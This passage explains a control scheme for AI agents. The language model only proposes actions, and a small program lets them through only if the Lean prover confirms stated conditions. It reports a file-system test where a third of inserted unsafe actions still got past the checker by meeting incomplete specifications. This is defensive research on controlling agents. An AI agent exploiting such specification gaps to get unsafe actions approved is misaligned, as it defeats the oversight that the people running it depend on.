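The part closest to guaranteed safe AI concerns agents, which are language models that take actions through software. The model may only propose an action, and a small program allows it if Lean confirms that it meets stated conditions. In a test on a simulated file system, this method blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. It didn't block any legitimate deletions or similar changes, but it fell short of the 95% target.

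The actions that got through met all the stated conditions, and the log showed which conditions to extend. A file system is far easier to model than a human body, so the missed third suggests a problem with writing specifications rather than modelling the physical world.
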